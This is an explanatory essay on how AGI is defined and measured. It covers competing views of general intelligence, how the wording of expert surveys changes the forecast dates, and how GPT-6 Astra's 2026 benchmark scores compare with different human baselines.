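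Developers have also changed how they train models. In mathematics and programming, software can often check answers, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from its successful ones as well as from human writing. Farrell and colleagues may still be right that adding more text and computing power to the old method would not have been enough.

Their view holds up better where nobody can check answers automatically. Software can verify a formal proof, but it can't verify that a novel is moving or that a housing policy is fair. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that GPT-6 Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. One user's impression is limited evidence, but it is compatible with the mathematical results, since a system can occasionally produce a very important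 proof and be uninspired the rest of the time.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a different case against the library comparison. He told Musser that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model acquires much broader abilities by mastering language. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In people, broader abilities are less tied to language, since some patients who lose their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic or play chess.

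The cultural-technology view is a good explanation of where a language model gets most of its knowledge, but a weaker one of what the model can do once developers give it tools, a goal and a way to check its work.

### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks developers have been pursuing the wrong goal. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "a human being is not an AGI". He said people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, so they rely on learning throughout their lives.

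He blames the confusion on two terms, "AGI" and "pre-training". Because researchers adopted "AGI" in reaction to "narrow AI", they came to imagine a machine that could do everything. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, seemed like a way to build that machine because more of it made models better at nearly everything. He says the two ideas together "overshot the target", which was a human being.

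Sutskever would instead build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little. Its owners would send one copy to learn programming and another to learn medicine, and each would make mistakes and improve on the job. Patel described this as a mind that can learn to do every job rather than one that already knows how.

A test on the first day would not show how well such a machine learns, which is the point of building it. Suppose a traditional model scores 80 out of 100 at some job and stays there, while the learner starts at 10 and gains 4 points a week.

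| Weeks on the job | Traditional model | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 50 |
| 17.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 90 |

On the first day, the traditional model looks eight times as good as the learner. An employer should choose the traditional model for a week of work but the learner for a year.

Sutskever thinks people have a better way of learning than today's models. A teenager can learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, without an instructor to score every move, because she can feel when she is doing badly. He grants that evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are probably too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he concludes that the advantage probably lies in how people learn.

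But his fifteen-year-old must know more than he suggests. An ordinary teenager knows that the dead stay dead and that cars don't get measles, the kind of common knowledge Lenat's team spent decades trying to write down for Cyc. Knowledge also makes learning easier. A doctor will understand an article about a new drug sooner than a bright student who knows no biology. A developer may therefore need a great deal of pooled knowledge to produce a good learner.

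### Why models stop learning after training

Current models are a long way from Sutskever's student because developers usually freeze the weights before release. Praise for a good answer may affect the rest of a conversation, but as Transformer explains, it doesn't change the weights. A million copies can therefore talk to a million people without learning anything from one another. The averaging Hinton describes gives models their advantage only during training. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in the Center for AI Safety's tests, which reflects the same limitation.

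Leaving the weights adjustable can also make a network lose old knowledge as it learns. A network spreads its knowledge over many weights, and each weight contributes to many pieces of knowledge, so training it only on Korean contract law may damage its French. Researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting" and have known about it for over 35 years. The human brain avoids the worst of it by storing new memories quickly and fairly separately in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly.

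Researchers disagree about how hard this will be to fix. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Sutskever's company seemed to have a model that updates its weights as it reads. The report relied on unnamed experts, and Sutskever did not comment, so it is weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

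If someone builds an AI that can learn on the job, copies of it might learn thousands of jobs and then combine what they have learned. Patel argues that the resulting model would be superintelligent in practice, even if it never redesigned itself, because it could do every job and people can't merge their minds. Sutskever agrees that rapid economic growth is likely but says the world is large and changes at its own pace.

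Patel's argument assumes that the copies can still merge after months in different jobs. Hinton's averaging is simplest when all copies have the same weights and combine their changes often. If a medical copy and a legal copy have drifted apart, averaging them might make each lose some of what it learned. But if merging works, Sutskever's ignorant student soon becomes the all-knowing machine he did not want to start with, and its knowledge could include things nobody has written down.

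### Chollet's measure of learning

A developer can give a system almost any level of skill by using enough training data. For this reason, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what the learner started with and how much the new tasks differed from familiar ones.

For a learner that reaches a given level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

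efficiency = D ÷ (P + E).

D is the difficulty of generalizing from what the learner has met before, P is its useful built-in knowledge, and E is the experience it needed. Suppose a girl and a program, both with P = 2, reach the same skill at a game with D = 12. If the girl needs 1 unit of experience and the program needs 46, her efficiency is 12 ÷ (2 + 1) = 4 and the program's is 12 ÷ (2 + 46) = 0.25. A test of skill would give them equal scores, but on Chollet's measure the girl is 16 times as intelligent.

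The hard part is deciding what to include in E. The teenager who learned to drive in ten hours had also been looking at the world for 15 years, or more than 75,000 waking hours, and including those hours changes E enormously. Chollet tried to limit the problem by using puzzles that need only what nearly everyone learns early, such as counting and recognizing objects. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in that series, uses unfamiliar games, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on it in September 2026 than any model had in March.

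Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn and reason much better. By this standard, reading 11,000 lifetimes of text counts against a model.

### How general is a human being?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, shares the emphasis on learning but wants to drop the word "general". He and three colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is specialized, and that we don't notice this because we can't see our own blind spots.

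Their argument begins with evolution, which made people good at what their ancestors needed for survival. We find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers it is the other way round. The paper then considers two reasons for calling people general:

- An ordinary educated person can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. But ask her to compose like Beethoven and the range looks much narrower.
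- Some person can specialize in almost anything. But Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, has spent most of his life on chess and still loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. The paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards.

Both reasons, according to LeCun and his colleagues, define generality by what people can do and then discover that people are general.

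Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected to this argument in December 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would have to do well in every possible environment. Hassabis wrote that brains "are in fact extremely general", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept* reports. He claims a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

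Ten lights, each on or off, can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for answering yes or no to each pattern, a number with 309 digits. People quickly learn a rule like "yes if more than five are on", but almost none of the possible rules can be summarized so briefly. A patient person could still write any rule's 1,024 answers on paper and look them up, which supports Hassabis. But the list for 100 lights would need about 10³⁰ lines, and LeCun's position is supported by the fact that nobody could write it.

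No computer could store that list either, so if failing at such problems makes people specialized, every machine anyone will ever build is specialized too. The argument is a good reason not to demand universal intelligence, but it doesn't show that people are narrow compared with the alternatives. Unlike a chess program, Carlsen can also cook dinner, learn Spanish and comfort a friend. Hassabis and Musk are right about the usual meaning of "general", but the chess example shows that the best human can be a low standard.

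LeCun and his colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. The standard is very high because the machine must be able to outperform the best human at every task, though it may take time to learn.

LeCun and his colleagues reject OpenAI's definition partly because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. But measuring how fast a machine learns also requires a list of things for it to learn. Their paper sets no time limit and leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful. Chollet, whose definition the paper largely follows, prefers to compare machines with people. LeCun and his colleagues think this comparison may lead researchers to neglect what people can't do.

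### Data, learning or specialists

Someone who wants the largest possible pool of human knowledge will pay for more text, bigger data centers and tools that make up for what the model lacks. A language model that is poor at long calculations can use a calculator, and one that lacks yesterday's news can search for it.

Richard Sutton, who helped develop the field of learning by trial and error, said in September 2025 that reliance on human data was reaching its limits and hindering both new knowledge and continual learning, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, instead learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, then won all 100 games against an earlier version that had learned partly from human games. This approach may be harder to apply to most jobs, which don't have a clear winner as Go does.

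Farrell and colleagues would put more resources into making models differ from one another, because a model that reproduces the most common patterns may make everyone's writing and thinking more alike. They suggest building groups of models that have different perspectives and debate one another, and studying the effects with social scientists.

Sutskever puts more faith in new ideas than in the largest computers. He points out that AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom in neural networks, trained on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the 2017 paper behind modern language models used more than 64. A company looking for a better way to learn may therefore need less computing power than one trying to build the best version of an existing model. That is still a lot of computing power, given that his own company had raised $3 billion by then.

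LeCun and his colleagues favor specialized systems that learn from unlabeled data and use world models, which predict what will happen in a compressed picture of a situation instead of predicting every word or pixel. They distrust word-by-word prediction because errors add up. If each word has a probability e of going wrong, the chance of n correct words is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001, a 1,000-word answer would be fully correct only 37% of the time, and a 100,000-word task would almost never succeed. But the formula assumes the model can't correct its mistakes. OpenAI's agents complete some long tasks without anyone stepping in, and they can run tests and fix what fails.

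The argument for specialists also depends on how much different tasks have in common. If a developer splits 100 units of computing power evenly among ten unrelated tasks, each gets 10, while a specialist gets all 100. If 60 units go into abilities that all ten tasks use, such as reading and reasoning, each task benefits from those 60 plus 4 of its own. The specialist still has more, with 100 units against 64, but the gap is much smaller. LeCun and his colleagues accept that learning several related tasks can help. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, and those two tasks have very little in common.

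A developer could also let a general model choose when to use a specialist program, such as AlphaFold for proteins. The paper allows for systems built this way, and many supporters of AGI would call the whole combination general.

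## Expert surveys: how the choice of comparison group affects the forecast date

Musk, Kurzweil and Legg each gave a date based on his own standard. In a survey, hundreds or thousands of people give dates for the same standard, so whoever writes the question has to decide which humans the machine must equal. The median date in recent surveys and forecasts ranges from 2028 to 2098, depending on the question.

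### A typical human in most professions

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of people in 2012 and 2013 when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defining it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because they thought "human-level intelligence" would meet resistance and "artificial general intelligence" would associate the survey with one camp. The median respondent gave such a machine a 50% chance of existing by 2040.

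"A typical human" is an odd standard for a profession, because a typical human can't, for example, remove an appendix. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon in that case, which would make skilled adults the comparison group. One expert replied that it was impossible to say what a typical human is, and answered only after some persuasion. Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to explain "most" too, which could mean most professions or the professions most people work in. OpenAI's charter has the same ambiguity.

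The date also depended on who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, and their median forecast was 2040. The median was 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 both for members of a Greek AI association and for respondents from the 100 most cited authors in the field. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 were among those most cited authors. The overall median of 2040 therefore depends a good deal on the answers of people who had chosen to work on general intelligence.

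Even the kind of average matters. The mean answer was 2081, because some respondents named years centuries away.

### The questions since then

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It collected its newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the analysis covers 1,580 respondents, with a response rate of about 10%. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately asks the same about every occupation. It doesn't specify whether those workers are average or the best.

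The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This requires more depth than matching an average worker, but excludes physical jobs such as plumbing and roofing.

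Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, defines two kinds of AI system by lists of tests. A "weakly general" system has to pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics and explore an old video game. A "general" system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, assemble a model car, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems. These lists mix several comparison groups, and the model car test has no comparison group.

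In the newest poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the poll's standard as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't originally trained for, at least as well as a well-trained human. Of the respondents, 22.3% said such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The first two groups total 46.6%, so the median respondent falls in the third, which expects it between 2029 and 2031.

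| Question | Who answered, and when | Standard | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (history) | 170 people from four groups, 2012–13 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Part of a sample of 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Part of the same sample | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
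| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | Four set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | Four harder tests, one of them physical | October 2032 |
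| Cybernews | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained human | 2029 to 2031 |

A higher standard doesn't reliably come with a later forecast date. "Every task, better and more cheaply" is far more demanding than "most professions, as well as a typical human", yet the two medians are only two years apart. Unlike the people surveyed in 2012, those surveyed in 2024 had seen ChatGPT.

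The surveys' dates also depend on different conditions. The institute's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and its experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it had arrived by then. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), so the unconditional date for even odds would be later. Müller and Bostrom excluded respondents who answered "never", about 4% for the even-odds question.

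Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report presented this as the probability of the scenario until a reader objected, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different, because someone who is sure that exactly 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario thinks there is no chance that a majority will.

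### Two questions in one survey

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to put different questions to comparable people at the same time. AI Impacts did this in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe a survey of 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted, who had published in one of six leading journals or conferences the year before. The two forecasts came about as follows:

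1. The survey software assigned questions at random. In the end, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 the question about occupations.
2. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within set periods, such as 10 or 20 years.
3. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, to estimate the probability for every year.
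4. They averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

The two groups were assigned at random, so they should have held much the same views. People also didn't sort themselves into groups by skipping questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

The two questions defined their milestones in nearly the same way. The task milestone would be reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation milestone applied the same standard to every job. Both questions included instructions to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

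The date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. AI Impacts has found a large gap between tasks and occupations in every edition of its survey, including the first, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes.

| Answers from | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (history) | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
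| 2022 (history) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 (history) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap recurred, so it is very unlikely to have been an accident of one sample. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected to have AI that does everything better than people and then "sit on that for several generations". No respondent has to believe this, because different people gave the two dates. But a typical respondent would probably have given a very different date if the software had assigned them the other question.

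### What could explain a gap of 69 years?

If a job is a bundle of tasks, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. The forecast date for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks. It might be earlier, since some tasks, such as settling a quarrel between one's own children, are not part of any occupation.

The objection that a job is more than its tasks explains the gap only if respondents forgot some of the work when they read "every task". A nurse takes blood pressure, updates records and comforts people, and she also decides what to do first when three patients call at once. That decision is a task too, but respondents may not have counted it.

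Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so respondents to the other question may have allowed for a war or some other disaster. This would explain most of the gap only if they expected interruptions lasting decades.

Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Other answers in the survey make this less convincing. Researchers expected machines to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, long before 2116. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents also had to name one that would be among the last to be automated, and many chose jobs like their own rather than manual work. The most common category was computer and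 mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

Some respondents probably ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when companies would actually replace their staff. This is an easy mistake to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, says the estimate for full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although respondents were asked to consider only feasibility. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, but human researchers checked it.

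The order of the questions may matter most. Before reaching the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would last especially long. Those who got the question about tasks could answer without picturing any hard case. Another result from the survey offers some support for this explanation. The forecast for solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years, three years later than the forecast for all tasks combined. Respondents can apparently place a single difficult example further away than a category that includes it.

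Averaging the responses could then enlarge the difference. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. If 30% of respondents think machines will practically never do some job, the average probability among the other 70% must reach 71% for the overall average to reach 50%. A minority of firm doubters can therefore delay the combined date by decades, and people may be more inclined to doubt after naming the hardest job they can think of. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment.

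The 2023 answers can't separate these explanations because the two questions differed in several ways at once. A new survey could use eight versions of the question, asking about tasks or occupations, with or without the assumption about disruption, and with or without the earlier questions about particular jobs. If it received 2,488 answers, as the two questions together did in 2023, each version would get about 311.

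### How much other details change the date

Even with the definition held constant, the forecast depended on whether people gave years for set probabilities or probabilities for set years. The first group put even odds of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues didn't know which form was more accurate, so they averaged the two groups with equal weight. Their 2047 forecast is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

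Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected the milestone 11 years earlier than the rest. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for the same question moved 13 years earlier. A difference of ten or fifteen years between two separate surveys is therefore weak evidence about the effect of wording. The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations is several times as large as any of these effects.

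Both dates may be poor forecasts. OpenAI has announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. If the solution is correct, AI did in 2026 what the researchers had expected around 2050. AI Impacts advises treating the results as rough estimates, but argues that they are still useful because governments have to base decisions on some guess about the future, and experts' guesses are better than unstated ones.

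### Same respondents, different humans

The 69-year gap is strong evidence that a question's wording affects the forecast date. It is weak evidence about the effect of the comparison group, because both questions refer to "human workers" and differ in the work the machine has to do.

An older survey comes closer to testing the effect of the comparison group. Müller and Bostrom report that Baum and two colleagues asked 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence when AI would reach three milestones. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade exam (meant for nine-year-olds), 2040 for passing the Turing test, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize, only 15 years after the third-grade exam.

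The sample is tiny and made up of enthusiasts who signed their names to their answers. The exam and the research are also different kinds of task, usually done by different people. The dates were poor forecasts too, as GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, 15 years earlier than forecast. The order of the dates is still informative, since the respondents evidently thought that a machine able to pass as an adult would have made most of the progress needed to win a Nobel Prize.

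Müller and Bostrom also changed the comparison group within their own survey. After asking about a typical human, they asked how long it would then take to reach machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. If the probability rises in a straight line between those points, it reaches 50% after about 19 years. The median chance within 30 years was 50% among the most cited AI authors and 90% among the general-intelligence researchers.

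So these experts expect perhaps two or three decades between AI that matches the typical human and AI that matches the best human. However, "greatly surpasses" requires more than beating the best human, and the respondents had already answered the first question when they reached the second.

A cleaner test would change only the comparison group. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a 2019 survey, has a suitable definition, under which machines must together perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". This specifies the workers, their rank and the year, so machines would be compared with surgeons at surgery rather than with typical humans. Half the respondents could forecast when machines will meet this definition, and the other half could do the same with "median" replaced by "best". The difference between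 the two dates would measure how much later experts expect machines to beat the best worker than the median one.

Forecasters would still disagree if AGI were better defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### How the definition disappears from the news

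The 2023 survey produced two dates. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* used the earlier one in its headline and put it 20 years away. An editor with the same results could have written that AI had a 50% chance of being able to do every job in 93 years. Each headline would have fairly summarized one survey question, but they would have given readers very different ideas about how urgently to prepare.

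The headline also left out the requirement that the machine be cheaper than human workers. A machine that outperformed everyone at every task and cost $1,000 an hour would fit the headline, but it would not meet the survey's definition if people did the work for less.

The 2025 paper *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* cites a survey from Bostrom's 2014 book for the claim that the median expert expected "human-level AI" around 2040 to 2050, but doesn't say which humans the AI would match. Müller and Bostrom, whose survey gave those dates, had deliberately left the phrase "human-level AI" out of their question.

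## GPT-6 Astra in 2026: one set of scores, several human baselines

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By September 6, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had both said that AGI was here. In the argument that followed, people drew opposite conclusions from the same test scores, partly because the tests compare machines with very different groups of people.

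### Where the human scores come from

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks, who later led the work on *A Definition of AGI*, and six colleagues published MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. People without special training, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, answered 34.5% correctly. The researchers estimated that experts would answer 89.8% correctly.

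Each question has four options. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest can expect a score of

s = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4.

A score of 34.5% therefore means that the untrained people knew about 13% of the answers.

Hendrycks and his colleagues estimated the 89.8% rather than measuring it. For questions from real exams, they used the 95th-percentile score, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such figure, they made an educated guess. The result represents a composite of strong candidates in 57 subjects, although Hendrycks later rejected an "aggregate" of this kind as a standard for AGI. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, nine points above the untrained people and 46 below the composite.

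GPQA, a 2023 test of biology, physics and chemistry, compares two groups of highly educated people. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled outsiders, such as a physicist answering a question about genetics, got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. MMLU's untrained people scored almost the same. A headline that a machine had "beaten non-experts" could refer to either group.

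AI companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The researchers chose mainly questions that both specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong. On this subset, the specialists' score rises to about 81% and the outsiders' falls to about 22%, which is worse than guessing. When OpenAI gave the Diamond questions to a new group of specialists in 2024, they scored 69.7%. We would expect a drop, because some of the original specialists' correct answers were lucky, and choosing questions by those answers inflated their score.

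The specialists' score is also a composite, since each answered questions only in their own field. A chemist who scored 81% in chemistry and 22% in the other two sciences would average about 42% if the three counted equally.

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, draws on far more people. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions, and the organizers accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed. No score exists for one group of people taking the whole exam. If each contributor could answer only their own two or three questions, each would score about 0.1%, while all of them together would score 100%.

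Even a score of 100% would show only that the answers match the official ones, some of which may be wrong. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology.

### Astra beside each group

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of results but no MMLU score. Leading models had come close to the estimated expert score on MMLU by 2023, when GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The announcement's table includes two tests from the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles.

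| Test | People | Their score | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Untrained people | 34.5% | Not listed |
| MMLU | Composite expert, estimated | 89.8% | Not listed |
| GPQA Diamond | Skilled outsiders with web search | About 22% | 96.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | OpenAI's specialists, 2024 | 69.7% | 96.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Specialists in the original study | About 81% | 96.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | No group took the whole exam | None | 57.2% |
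| ARC-AGI-2 | Average participant | 60% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Panel, counting any task that at least two people solved | 100% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Average participant on easier games, OpenAI's estimate | 48% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Panel, counting any game that at least two people solved | 100% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

Astra beats every group in the GPQA rows, so the choice of human baseline doesn't change the verdict there. On Humanity's Last Exam, its 57.2% would be far above any individual's score but well below that of all the contributors combined. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 65.0% in OpenAI's own table.

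*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 forum post, gives the human figures for ARC-AGI-2. Typical people off the street averaged 60%, but each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. Astra's 95% is well above the average participant's score and slightly below the panel's combined 100%. When the post appeared, o3 scored below both.

### A game without instructions

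ARC-AGI-3 played a larger part in the dispute than the other tests. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, and it applies his idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 25 of which are public. AI companies can't see the other 110, which are harder for both people and machines. Astra's scores come from the 55 "semi-private" games.

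Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell but receives no instructions, not even about how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowing a lot doesn't help much. An easy opening level introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs:

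1. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by number of moves. The median of these people is the human baseline, h.
2. A machine that completes the level in a moves earns (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115%. If the baseline is 10 moves and the machine takes 100, it earns 1%.
3. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, they make up 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score.
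4. A machine can't score more on a game than the share of these weights that it has completed. If it stops after three levels, the maximum is 6/15, or 40%.
5. The final score is the average over all games.

Squaring penalizes wasted moves severely. A machine that finishes every level but takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, less than a machine that plays three of the five levels efficiently and then gets stuck.

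### What it means that "humans" solve every game

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, usually about ten on each game. Participants saw each game only once and received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people had completed all its levels, and the designers revised or dropped the others. They tested 414 candidate games and kept 135.

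The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true because of how the games were selected, and it is weak evidence of how well any one person would do. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. All ten players solved one of them, but only 2 of 14 solved another. In total, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

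A small panel can do very well even when each member usually fails. If each of ten people independently has a 42% chance of solving a game, the chance that at least two of them solve it is about 96%. Like the composite expert, the panel gets credit for whichever members succeed.

momom2, a user of an online forum, complained that contrasting "100%" for people with under 1% for the AI models of March 2026 was "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen the measure to get the result they wanted. The complaint is fair about the 100%. But the foundation had a good reason for its rule, because a game that no person can solve wouldn't help identify what people can do and machines can't. It also published the rule and the results showing how often people fail.

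### Ten players and four honest headlines

One group of people can produce many human scores. In an invented example, ten people try a game with five levels, and the baseline is 20 moves on every level.

| Players | Levels completed | Moves on each level | Score per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 18 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 64% |
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 25% |
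| 5 | 2 | 20 | 20% |

A journalist could truthfully write that humans can solve this game, that half of them fail it, that the average human scores 49%, or that the median human who finishes it scores 100%.

Suppose a machine takes 20 moves on each of the first four levels and never completes the fifth. It scores 10/15, or about 67%. That is 18 points above the human average, although half the humans finished the game and the machine didn't. It also outscores two of the people who finished, because they wasted moves.

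The average in the example is close to a real estimate. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated from the published records of people's games that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, since its model GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the same games with the company's preferred settings. But the estimate is plausible, because people completed only 42% of their attempts.

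The 48% is for the public games, but Astra played the semi-private ones. People would probably do worse on the semi-private games, so Astra's lead over the average person may be larger than in the table. But the testers earned their bonus for solving games, regardless of how many moves they took. They might have used fewer if they had known that moves counted, though the AI models weren't told either.

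### Why Astra has two scores

The software around a model, called a harness, determines what the model sees and what it can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra has to decide what to write in its notes and carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's memory features, which also keep Astra's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations instead of dropping them.

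The foundation ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, of which the table shows three.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra does better at the lowest effort setting with the adapter than at the highest without the adapter. Memory matters more than extra reasoning in these games, which makes sense because the player learns something about the rules from each move.

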